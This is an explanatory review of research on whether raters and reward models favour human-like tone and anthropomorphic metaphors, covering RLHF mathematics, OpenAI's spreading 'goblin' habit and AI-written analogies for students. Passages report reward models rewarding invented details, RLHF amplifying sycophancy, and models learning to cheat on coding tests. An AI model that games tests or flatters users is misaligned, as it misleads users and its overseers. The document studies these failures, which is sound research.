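To check the score, four students who knew the project labelled 60 AI answers and 60 web passages as human-like or not. They agreed with one another fairly well, and the texts they called human-like scored higher on average. High-scoring answers tend to contain "I", other pronouns and warm words, while low-scoring answers tend to be longer and more analytical, with longer words.

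HumT therefore measures how human the speaker sounds, not how the text describes its subject. The chatty explanation of antibiotic resistance should score high because a person would say "Ooh, I love this question!", even though the explanation describes bacteria literally. "The bacteria learn to fight back" could come from an encyclopaedia, so it may score no higher than the literal version. Raters could dislike a chatty AI and still like anthropomorphic metaphors in explanations.

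### Raters choose slightly less human-like answers

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preference data. In three of the collections, people compared answers from chatbots. In another, an AI model did the judging, and the fifth consists of Reddit comments and the votes they received. Across these collections, the preferred answers had lower HumT scores on average, meaning they sounded less human.

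The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people in many countries talked to more than 20 chatbots and rated their answers. The ratio of "he said" or "she said" to "it said" was about 4% lower for the answers they preferred. With so many examples, even a tiny average difference is statistically significant, but a 4% gap would rarely help predict which of two answers a rater chose.

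The paper's text gives the PRISM averages as 0.08 for preferred answers and 0.04 for the others, which would make the preferred answers more human-like. The two numbers are probably swapped, because the same passage concludes that the preferred answers are 4% less human-like. A later experiment supports that conclusion. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen pairs from PRISM and two other collections, and its answers became less human-like.

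Some of the raters' apparent dislike of human-like tone may be a liking for long answers. Low-HumT answers tend to be longer, and Cheng and colleagues compared average scores without adjusting for length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers from PRISM and found that ratings depended on length more than on any other feature they measured. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and people also perceived longer answers as more factual.

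The quality of the answers might also explain the raters' choices. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously, so that the program could do other work while waiting for a task to finish. One model's answer began, "No problem, I can help you with that!" The other model, which was probably better, went straight to a list of methods, and the rater preferred its answer. The rater might have chosen that answer even if it had also opened with a friendly remark.

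The pattern holds across most subjects. Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, into ten topics. Preferred answers were less human-like in all ten, although the difference for mathematics could be due to chance. One topic was academic questions, the closest of the ten to what people would ask an AI tutor. In PRISM, raters' age, gender, race and familiarity with chatbots made no significant difference.

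One of two possible exceptions is when PRISM users opened with a greeting. The answers they preferred were then 3% more human-like, which would make sense if the alternative to a friendly reply was a curt one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The other exception is clearer and concerns RewardBench, a set of paired answers that developers use to test reward models. One answer in each pair is labelled as better, and a reward model passes if it scores that answer higher. In RewardBench's Chat section, the answers labelled as better were significantly more human-like. In one pair, the better answer supposedly began "Sure, I can help with that!", while the other answered the question directly. Chat makes up a quarter of the overall score, so a developer who picks the reward model with the best result may pick one that rewards friendly openings, even if most users don't like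 them.

Other parts of RewardBench have the opposite bias. In one set of mathematics problems, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A reward model could score well on that set by marking down any answer that contains "I", without checking the mathematics.

### A model trained to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues also trained a small open model, a version of Llama 3, to use a less human-like tone. They trained it on 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer had the lower HumT score, without a separate reward model. The resulting model, DumT, sounded less human than both the original Llama model and a version trained on 500 random pairs.

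In a later test, 492 Americans compared answers from DumT and the original model to 500 questions on which DumT's answer was clearly less human-like. Three people judged each question. The majority preferred DumT's answer for 40% of the questions and the original's for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a developer can remove much of an AI's friendliness without annoying users, but not that users prefer an AI without it.

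The participants' comments help explain the near tie. Some liked the original model because it was "personable" or "engaging", while others found it too friendly. Its answer to a user who asked why the sky is blue began with "What a great question!" and introduced the explanation as "a fascinating story". One participant complained of "bestie vibes". DumT's answer began with how gas molecules in the air scatter sunlight. Neither answer described sunlight or gas as wanting anything, so the complaint was only about the AI's manner.

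People who preferred DumT mainly said that its answers contained more information in fewer words and that it did not pretend to have feelings. One participant wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". Neither reason counts against an anthropomorphic metaphor such as "The bacteria learn to fight back", which is shorter than the literal explanation and attributes no feelings to the AI. Raters who dislike compliments on their questions may therefore not object to such metaphors.

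### Slang on Reddit, formality in PRISM

Averages across several sets of human feedback can hide opposite preferences in the individual sets. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish chosen from rejected answers in seven such sets, without choosing the features in advance.

1. They converted each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a small neural network to describe these differences using 32 features for each collection, of which about four applied to any one pair.
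2. A language model looked at five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that did not fit the feature.
3. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

The features captured about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about raters' choices. Several of them concern tone.

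| Where the ratings came from | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone that avoids partisan language | +9 |
| HH-RLHF, an early collection used to train assistants | Substantive advice instead of brief, enthusiastic affirmation | +6 |
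| HH-RLHF | A closing question such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
| Arena | No pleasantries or comments about the answer itself | +5 |
| Arena | No commentary or small talk | −6 |

The two results for Arena, the newer name of Chatbot Arena, nearly cancel out. Only 7 of the 22 features that Movva and colleagues could describe in the Arena data reliably predicted users' choices, so effects of five or six points may be chance. In a separate analysis, an AI judge labelled up to 10,000 pairs from each collection for the same set of features. Arena and Reddit users strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it more than any other feature on the list.

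These results are hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred less human-like answers in the Reddit and Arena data too. Informality and HumT are not identical, and Movva and colleagues used newer Arena votes. They also adjusted for length, which would matter a great deal if low-HumT answers had won partly because they were longer. Neither team changed only the tone of an answer, so the disagreement is unresolved.

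Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, although they kept doubtful cases. They wanted to study taste, and their method cannot detect whether an answer is right. They meant to exclude questions like "Why do bacteria become resistant to antibiotics?" The preferences in the table may therefore not apply to science explanations, since someone who enjoys a joke in an answer about dating may want plain facts about a prescription.

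None of the 160 features that Movva and colleagues could describe concerns metaphor. This is only weak evidence that raters are indifferent to metaphors, because a figure of speech found in few answers was unlikely to become one of 32 features. Movva and colleagues also point out that a model can learn from a feature that did not affect anyone's choice. If well-informed answers contained more anthropomorphic metaphors, raters might choose those answers for their information, and a reward model could learn to score the metaphors higher.

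There is less evidence about science writing. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. The clarity ratings measured only how clear the texts seemed to the raters.

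"Human-like" can also mean resembling what people write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained models that could tell human answers from AI answers almost every time, then used them to score how human-like the answers were in three collections of preference data. People were hardly more likely to have chosen the more human-like answer, and among answers of similar length, the link disappeared or reversed. People may want an assistant to be more patient and thorough than they would be themselves.

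### Reward models don't simply copy raters

Knowing exactly what raters prefer would not settle what a reward model favours, because the two can differ. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested preferences in creative and other subjective writing. Reward models agreed with people's choices 58.2% of the time on average, and general-purpose AI judges agreed 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

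*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five habits of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each habit, the study used 100 questions. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to exaggerate the habit, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ as nearly as possible in only one feature. Any quirks the model added should appear in both versions because both are rewrites. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people said which answer they preferred.

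The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time on jargon and on vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on list formatting, because both the models and the people favoured lists. The jargon was extreme. In one answer about exercise, "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" replaced a statement that it helps maintain healthy blood pressure. Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

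Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, though they may have chosen some of those answers for their greater expertise. Across all five habits, the amount of the habit in an answer correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices in the experiment. Training had apparently turned a slight preference in the data into a much stronger one. When the researchers retrained the models on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

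These findings lead to conflicting predictions about anthropomorphic metaphor. A reward model biased towards jargon might score an explanation that uses "chance mutations" and "selection" above one that says bacteria fight back. But a bias towards vague claims might raise the metaphor's score, since "they get better at defending themselves" gives no detail about how.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, offer a measure that could settle the question for any given reward model. They call any describable feature of a text an attribute, A. To find a reward model's bias towards A, they create counterfactual pairs for many questions, score both answers in each pair and average the differences:

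R(A) = average of [ score of the answer with A − score of the answer without A ]

Suppose a reward model scores three metaphorical explanations 2.1, 1.4 and 3.0, and their literal counterparts 1.6, 1.5 and 2.2. The differences are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.8, so their mean, R(A), is 0.4. The formula developers normally use to turn scores into predicted choices predicts that, with a difference of 0.4, raters would pick the metaphor about 60% of the time.

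Wang and colleagues used a language model to suggest attributes that a reward model might favour, then tested them and refined the most promising ones. Three language models from different companies rewrote the answers, to reduce the risk of a false result from one model's quirks. An attribute counted as a bias only if the reward model favoured it and a separate AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not.

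They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Of 17 suspected biases, 10 also appeared on new questions. On questions about political opinions, for example, the reward model scored answers with three spaces between words higher. In a follow-up test with questions about events that never happened, it scored answers with invented details 2.5 points higher on average than plainer, accurate ones, although the AI judge preferred the invented details only 16% of the time.

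Some preferences depended on the topic. Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists in answers to how-to questions, but not across a broad mixture of questions. It might also favour metaphors in explanations of biology but not in advice about taxes.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model and identified polished or prestigious language and redundant elaboration as possible biases. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on emotionally responsive chatbots, found that AI judges were poor at recognising human-like expression. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42% of the test set right. The project then trained its own reward model to recognise such expression. An early version ignored the context of the conversation, and the chatbot trained with it learned to sound natural at the expense of logical consistency.

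### How to run the missing test

The four explanations of antibiotic resistance given earlier would not work as test material, because they differ in length, tone and content as well as in metaphor. The unmarked version describes bacteria as learners and also leaves out the real cause, and a rater might like the metaphor without noticing the omission. To test the two separately, researchers could write four short answers to each question.

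| | Literal | Metaphorical |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives the cause** | "A few bacteria already carry a chance mutation that protects them from the drug. The rest die, and the protected ones multiply." | "A few bacteria already carry a chance mutation that tells them how to beat the drug. The rest die, and the clever ones multiply." |
| **Leaves out the cause** | "Bacteria exposed to the drug become resistant over time, and the drug gradually stops working." | "Bacteria exposed to the drug learn to fight back over time, and the drug gradually stops working." |

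The two answers in each row make the same factual claims in nearly the same number of words, and none of the four greets the reader or uses "I". R(A) for anthropomorphic metaphor is the difference in score within rows, averaged over many questions. For learners, the most important comparison is the diagonal one, between the metaphorical answer that leaves out the cause and the literal answer that gives it. If the metaphorical answer scores higher, training on these judgements would favour explanations that are more likely to mislead.

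A language model would probably have to write most of the pairs, and a model asked to add a metaphor may also make the answer chattier. Researchers could check for this by confirming that the two answers in a pair have similar HumT scores but different AnthroScores. AnthroScore is an earlier measure that Cheng developed with other colleagues. As Cheng and colleagues explain, it concerns how a text describes a named entity, such as "the AI" in "The AI is my best friend". It hides the entity's name and uses a language model to calculate whether a word like "she" or a word like "it" fits the gap better. For example, "she" fits better in "___ learns to fight back" than in "___ carries a mutation".

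Researchers using AnthroScore should score sentences about a single bacterium, because "they" can refer to people or to microbes. The measure may also fail to distinguish "the bacterium learned" from "it is as if the bacterium learned", so it is useful for checking the material but not for judging whether a metaphor is safe.

Reward models from several developers could then score the answers, while people who have and haven't studied biology choose between them. Wang and colleagues' definition of bias would not be enough, because an AI judge might favour the metaphor as much as the reward model does, and the bias would go unnoticed. It would be better to test what readers learn. Each person in another group could read one version and say which bacteria in a dish would survive the drug, and researchers could see whether the versions with higher scores led to more wrong answers.

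The test would have to be fairly large. If people chose the metaphor 60% of the time, about 200 independent judgements would usually be enough to detect the preference. Detecting a 55% preference, close to the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in their training data, would take nearly 800. The judgements should also cover dozens of topics, since a result based only on bacteria might reflect people's attitudes to bacteria rather than to the metaphor.

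## What happens when training rewards a kind of metaphor?

Even without a direct test of whether reward models favour anthropomorphic metaphors, we can use the standard mathematics of training to predict how a given difference in score would affect a model's writing. A slight preference can change a tutor's writing a great deal. But the goblins in OpenAI's models spread partly in a way that this mathematics doesn't cover.

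### From a small preference to a habit

Take two answers to the same question, one metaphorical and one literal, and let d be the metaphorical answer's score minus the literal answer's. Developers usually assume that scores and raters' choices are related like this:

Probability that a rater prefers the metaphor = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If d is 0, the probability is 50%. If d is 0.2, exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, so the probability is 1 ÷ 1.82, or about 55%. The reward model infers scores from raters' choices, so if raters pick the metaphor 55% of the time, it should learn a gap of about 0.2.

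The training described here, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would lead the tutor to give only the highest-scoring answer if its sole aim were to maximise the score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that split raters 51 to 49. The tutor would give the one that slightly more raters preferred every time.

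Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and train the tutor to maximise

average score − b × drift

Drift is the average, over the tutor's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The number b is the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the best solution to this problem, in which the probability of an answer y is

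new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y) ÷ b) ÷ Z

where r(y) is the answer's score and Z is whatever number makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this equation for the metaphorical answer by the same equation for the literal one cancels Z and leaves

new odds of the metaphor = old odds × exp(d ÷ b)

The odds are the probability of the metaphor divided by the probability of the literal answer. Suppose a tutor starts by using the metaphor 20% of the time, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. With d at 0.2 and b at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(2), which is about 7.4. This raises the odds to 1.85, so the tutor uses the metaphor about 65% of the time.

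| Penalty strength b | Metaphor use if raters prefer it 55% of the time (d = 0.2) | Metaphor use if raters prefer it 60% of the time (d = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 93% | over 99% |

These figures are only an illustration, because the real d is unknown and the strength of a given b depends on the scale of the scores. The figures also depend on how often the tutor used the metaphor at the start. With d at 0.2 and b at 0.1, a tutor that began with the metaphor in 1% of its answers would reach only 7%, and one that never used it would stay at 0%.

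Xiao and colleagues show that this exaggeration can occur even when the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly, because it comes from the way training uses the scores. They propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that encourages varied answers, which in theory makes the tutor's choices match the raters'. In tests on two fairly small models, this brought answers 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences, by a measure they devised. But if 55% of raters preferred a misleading metaphor to the literal answer, a tutor that matched them exactly would still use the metaphor more often.

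Collecting more ratings might not help either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research finding that raters tend to favour answers the starting model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this preference for conventional text. It might favour stock phrases such as "the atom wants an electron", because they are common in the writing models learn from.

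### When the average misleads

The formula for the odds assumes that the metaphor raises every answer's score by the same amount. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) covers the case where the amount varies. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Training makes the feature more common if the average of exp(r ÷ b) is higher among answers that have it than among answers that don't. When b is small, a few very high scores can dominate that average.

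Suppose every literal answer scores 0. Nine in ten metaphorical answers score −0.1, but one in ten is unusually vivid and scores 0.5. Metaphorical answers then average −0.04, slightly below literal ones. With b at 1, the tutor's use of metaphor stays close to 20%. With b at 0.1, it rises to 79%, and almost all the metaphors are vivid ones. The average difference R(A), proposed earlier to test a reward model for this bias, would be negative here and would not reveal the problem. Researchers should therefore also check which answers get the very highest scores.

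Raters can also prefer the metaphor in most comparisons without giving it a higher average score. If 55% of them choose it in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, perhaps because the metaphor there is absurd, its average advantage is about −0.11 in log-odds. The large loss in the tenth pair outweighs the small wins in the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. When they chose from more answers, the one they kept agreed with the mistake more often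 on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The average scores thus predicted the direction of the change, but the researchers did not check its size against the formula.

Real training also differs from the formula. Developers often stop before the tutor reaches the best solution, which would leave the metaphor less common than the table predicts. Reward models learn from a limited number of choices. The formula also treats each question separately, so a reward given in one setting should have no effect in another, but in the goblin case it did.

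### Where the goblins came from

Users complained about ChatGPT's overfamiliar tone in November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words when they looked into the complaints. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. After it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the words became even more common, and some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation", as Gizmodo reported.

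A second investigation found that the goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its hidden instructions described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had simply picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

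OpenAI had trained the model to adopt this personality using a reward for suitably nerdy answers. Its researchers compared answers from training that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher. That percentage doesn't measure how large the differences were, so it can't supply a value of d for the formula.

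The reward explained why ChatGPT mentioned goblins when using its Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without that personality. OpenAI reviewed the training run and compared how often the creatures appeared in answers written with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in both, although only the answers with the instructions had earned the reward. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one can make them more likely in the other. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the other answers.

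Later training could then reinforce it through a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these happen to mention goblins.
2. The model starts to mention goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for the model to imitate.
4. The model learns from the examples that goblins are normal, and mentions them more readily.

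In the earlier illustration, one round of training raised the metaphor's frequency from 20% to 65%. A second round from that model, with the same reward and penalty, would raise it to 93%. The penalty measures drift from the model that starts each round, so it doesn't discourage a habit that model already has.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The examples GPT-5.5 was learning to imitate included many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

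OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. As a stopgap, they instructed the model never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An instruction like this can suppress a habit in one product without removing it from the model.

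Anthropomorphic metaphors would be much harder to filter out. "Goblin" is a rare word that few answers need, but OpenAI still had to make an exception for frogs because most mentions of them were legitimate. "Want" and "learn" are among the most common verbs in English. A filter that removed every answer containing "learn" would delete accurate explanations of how children learn to read, but keep answers that say bacteria "outsmart" a drug.

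The case shows that a developer can reward a style for months without noticing which figure of speech it is spreading. A few extra uses of "want" would be far harder to notice than goblins. But the case doesn't show that training favours anthropomorphic metaphors in explanations, since a goblin metaphor need not attribute wishes to anything. The reward was also meant to produce a particular persona. OpenAI does not report whether ordinary raters liked the goblins, and it did not measure whether anyone learned more or less from the answers that contained them.

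### Rebuilding the habit in small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced the spread of goblins under controlled conditions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they trained two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin". Every training example began with the same instruction, and the researchers then counted how often the word appeared under that instruction and under others. The models learned by imitating examples, without a reward, so the experiment corresponds to the later part of OpenAI's feedback loop.

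How far the goblin habit spread depended on the instruction used in training. When that was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the same instruction and 39% under others. The other model's figures were 60% and 51%. With more distinctive training instructions, the habit spread much less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences all its others, so a habit learned in a persona close to the default spreads widely. Across 120 trained models and four habits, including goblins and cheating on coding tests, habits tended to spread less when the training instruction put the model in a state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

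This fits OpenAI's experience only partly. One of the distinctive instructions was for a "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like OpenAI's Nerdy persona. The model that learned to mention goblins under that instruction mentioned them 62 percentage points less often under other instructions, so the habit hardly spread. The habit spread widely from Nerdy, possibly because OpenAI used a reward, a far larger model and several stages of training. Most AI tutors probably speak in something close to the default persona, and a habit learned there would probably appear everywhere.

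Zhao and colleagues also contained the spread by penalising the model, while training it under one instruction, for changing how it answered with no instruction. When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", goblins under other instructions fell from 39% to about 4% in one model and from 51% to about 6% in the other, but they remained as common as before under the training instruction. In an experiment with a real reward, where a model had learned to cheat on programming problems in 42–55% of its answers, a related penalty cut cheating to 0.2% or less and kept most of the improvement in the model's programming.

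A company that wants one playful persona and a sober default could use this method. The method would not help if the default already used the metaphors, because the penalty would preserve them.

### Correcting the reward

Developers can also try to correct the scores before the tutor learns from them, most simply by subtracting a fixed amount from every answer that contains the unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from making the feature more common. If the metaphor raises every score by d, the deduction is also d, and the tutor keeps using the metaphor 20% of the time, as it did at the start.

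The deduction needs a program that recognises the feature reliably, because training will tend to exploit its errors. If the program catches "wants" but misses "is desperate for", the tutor may start describing atoms as desperate. The program would also have to distinguish an unmarked metaphor from one that the answer explains, unless the developer is content to discourage both.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the reward model from the inside, with a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the answer into a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect answers with a feature and matching answers without it, average the lists for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p that stands for the feature. They then remove that direction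 from each new answer:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the answer's list extends in the direction p. If h were just (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected list would be (0, 4). The reward model scores the corrected list as usual, without retraining.

In tests on five reward models, the method reduced biases related to answer length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of options. An older model favoured long-winded solutions to school mathematics problems, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Correcting all three biases at once lowered the models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

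A reward model that is biased against hedging might penalise a tutor for marking its metaphors, because "it is as if the bacteria learned" sounds more tentative than "the bacteria learned". But "as if" signals a metaphor rather than doubt about the facts, and nobody has tested whether reward models treat the two alike.

Mechanistic reward shaping failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models less likely to agree with users who were wrong without also making them less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing some other loss. They also had no simple fix for the reward models' tendency to favour the writing styles of particular AI models. Most of their tests used questions with checkable answers, and explanations are harder to mark.

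Anthropomorphic metaphor could be either kind of bias. Verbs such as "want" and "decide" might leave a simple trace that is easy to remove. But explanations that use them are often also short, concrete and free of jargon, so removing the metaphor's direction might also remove some of the credit for clarity. The method also can't easily make an exception for metaphors that help, since it discounts the feature wherever it appears.

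*RewardExplainer* tries to identify which behaviours a reward model scores highly. A language model compares two scored answers and suggests specific behaviours that might explain the difference. A second model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. Training on explanations that passed and failed raised the success rate, which reached 48% for one reward model, compared with 36% when GPT-4o suggested the explanations.

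One of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, gave higher scores to friendly, validating conversation and to direct answers without digressions. In one example, another model scored a plain account of how red and blue make purple above a chatty one that ended "Kind of interesting how that works, right?" These preferences concern tone, but the same procedure could uncover a preference for metaphors even if nobody suspected one beforehand.

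The researchers then retrained three reward models to resist the biases they had found. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, added a suspicious behaviour to the losing answer, and trained the model to keep preferring the winner. For comparison, they trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The results on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features fool a reward model, were as follows.

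| Reward model | Before | Ordinary extra data | Targeted extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data produced more than half the improvement in every case. Targeting the biases added about three points for the two weaker models and less than half a point for Skywork, the strongest. Skywork also became slightly worse at resisting sycophantic answers. On a separate test of general judgement, one model improved slightly and the other two declined slightly.

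A developer could apply this to metaphors by taking pairs in which the better answer explains resistance through chance mutations and rewriting the worse answer to say that bacteria "learn to fight back". The reward model would then learn not to favor a lively metaphor when the cause is missing. But if metaphors appeared only in the worse answers, the model might learn to penalize every metaphor, much as the newer reward models learned to penalize length. The training data would therefore also need pairs in which the better answer uses a metaphor and gives the cause.

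## What does this mean for AI tutors?

Language models often explain things by analogy. In *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (2025), AI models explaining physics to second graders used analogies, while college students given the same task seldom did. Only a few researchers have tested whether such analogies help students learn, and they have mostly studied ordinary comparisons, such as a protein to a conveyor belt, rather than anthropomorphic metaphors. Still, their experiments show that a tutor's explanation can raise students' confidence more than their scores.

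### Analogies written by a language model

*Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested analogies written by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, at a Chinese high school. There, 49 students took a test of 20 multiple-choice questions on four topics they had not yet studied: blood sugar regulation, immune response, wave-particle duality, and nuclear fission and fusion. All of them could consult textbook explanations during the test, and about half also had an analogy for each topic. The analysis covered the 22 students in each group who completed the test.

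Students with the analogies scored higher in biology, by a barely statistically significant margin, but not in physics. Four of them said in interviews that the biology passages were long and the analogies helped them follow the text, while the physics passages were short enough to understand directly. The comparison between subjects isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers chose two correct analogies for biology, but for physics they chose one that was wrong and one that required students to imagine something that doesn't exist.

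Students' confidence rose in both subjects, most clearly for wave-particle duality, where the analogy did not significantly improve scores. Within each topic and group, confidence was almost unrelated to how many questions students got right. If a tutor asks "Does that make sense?", a yes is therefore weak evidence that the student has understood.

GPT-4o also made many mistakes. Shao and colleagues judged only 16 of its first 30 analogies to be correct. They then added four rules to their instructions, including one against inventing similarities, and again got 16 correct analogies out of 30. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

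A correct analogy can also mislead. On one question about immunity, students given the analogy were 27 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than students without it. The textbook explained which cells recognise a germ and which cells release antibodies against it, but the analogy covered only the antibodies. Some students apparently concluded that the cells that release antibodies also recognise the germ. Two students said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. The groups were small, so the gap could be due to chance, but the mistake matches what the analogy left out. Similarly, a student who reads only that bacteria "learn to fight back" has no sign that the explanation is incomplete.

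Teachers can fill such gaps. In a second study, a physics teacher and a biology teacher each used GPT-4o's analogies in one class for a week and taught another class as usual. They kept 6 of the 13 analogies they received and changed 3 of those. One analogy compared antibodies to security guards who patrol a building and eliminate intruders. The biology teacher changed it so that the guards capture the intruders and then hand them to the police or give them a stern lecture. The edit made the antibodies sound more human, but it arguably fits the biology better, since antibodies often mark a germ for other cells to destroy. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a homework assignment. This is weak evidence, because he compared only two classes and knew which one had the analogies.

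Newer models still produce flawed comparisons. Bernstein and Sibia (2026), in *Flawed but Memorable*, asked ten computing students to criticise explanations from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each student read plain explanations of two programming ideas, along with analogies based on their own hobbies. Most found the analogies more engaging or memorable, but they disagreed about whether to trust them more. They noticed some flaws only because they knew the hobby well. One analogy compared a linked list, a chain of items in which each points to the next, to a voyage between islands in the manga *One Piece*. A fan pointed out that the voyage ends where it began, while this kind of list stops at its last item. All ten students had already studied linked lists, so they could check both sides of the comparison, but a beginner could check only the details about the manga.

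Two of the criticisms concerned human-like wording. One student wanted to replace "remembering" with a statement that each item points to the memory address of the next. Another objected to a video-editing analogy in which a clip "knows what's next", because the playhead should be the one that knows. That student didn't mind an object knowing something and only corrected which object it was. Even the plain technical explanation, which the researchers requested without a theme, described nodes that "only know about the one that comes after them". Programmers can easily translate this to mean that each node stores a reference to the next, but asking for a technical explanation did not prevent the anthropomorphic wording.

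Nobody seems to have counted how often language models use anthropomorphic or purpose-based wording when they explain science, so it is unclear whether students get more of it from an AI tutor than from a lecturer. Researchers could find out by analyzing a large sample of AI answers with the method that Betz and colleagues used on biology lectures.

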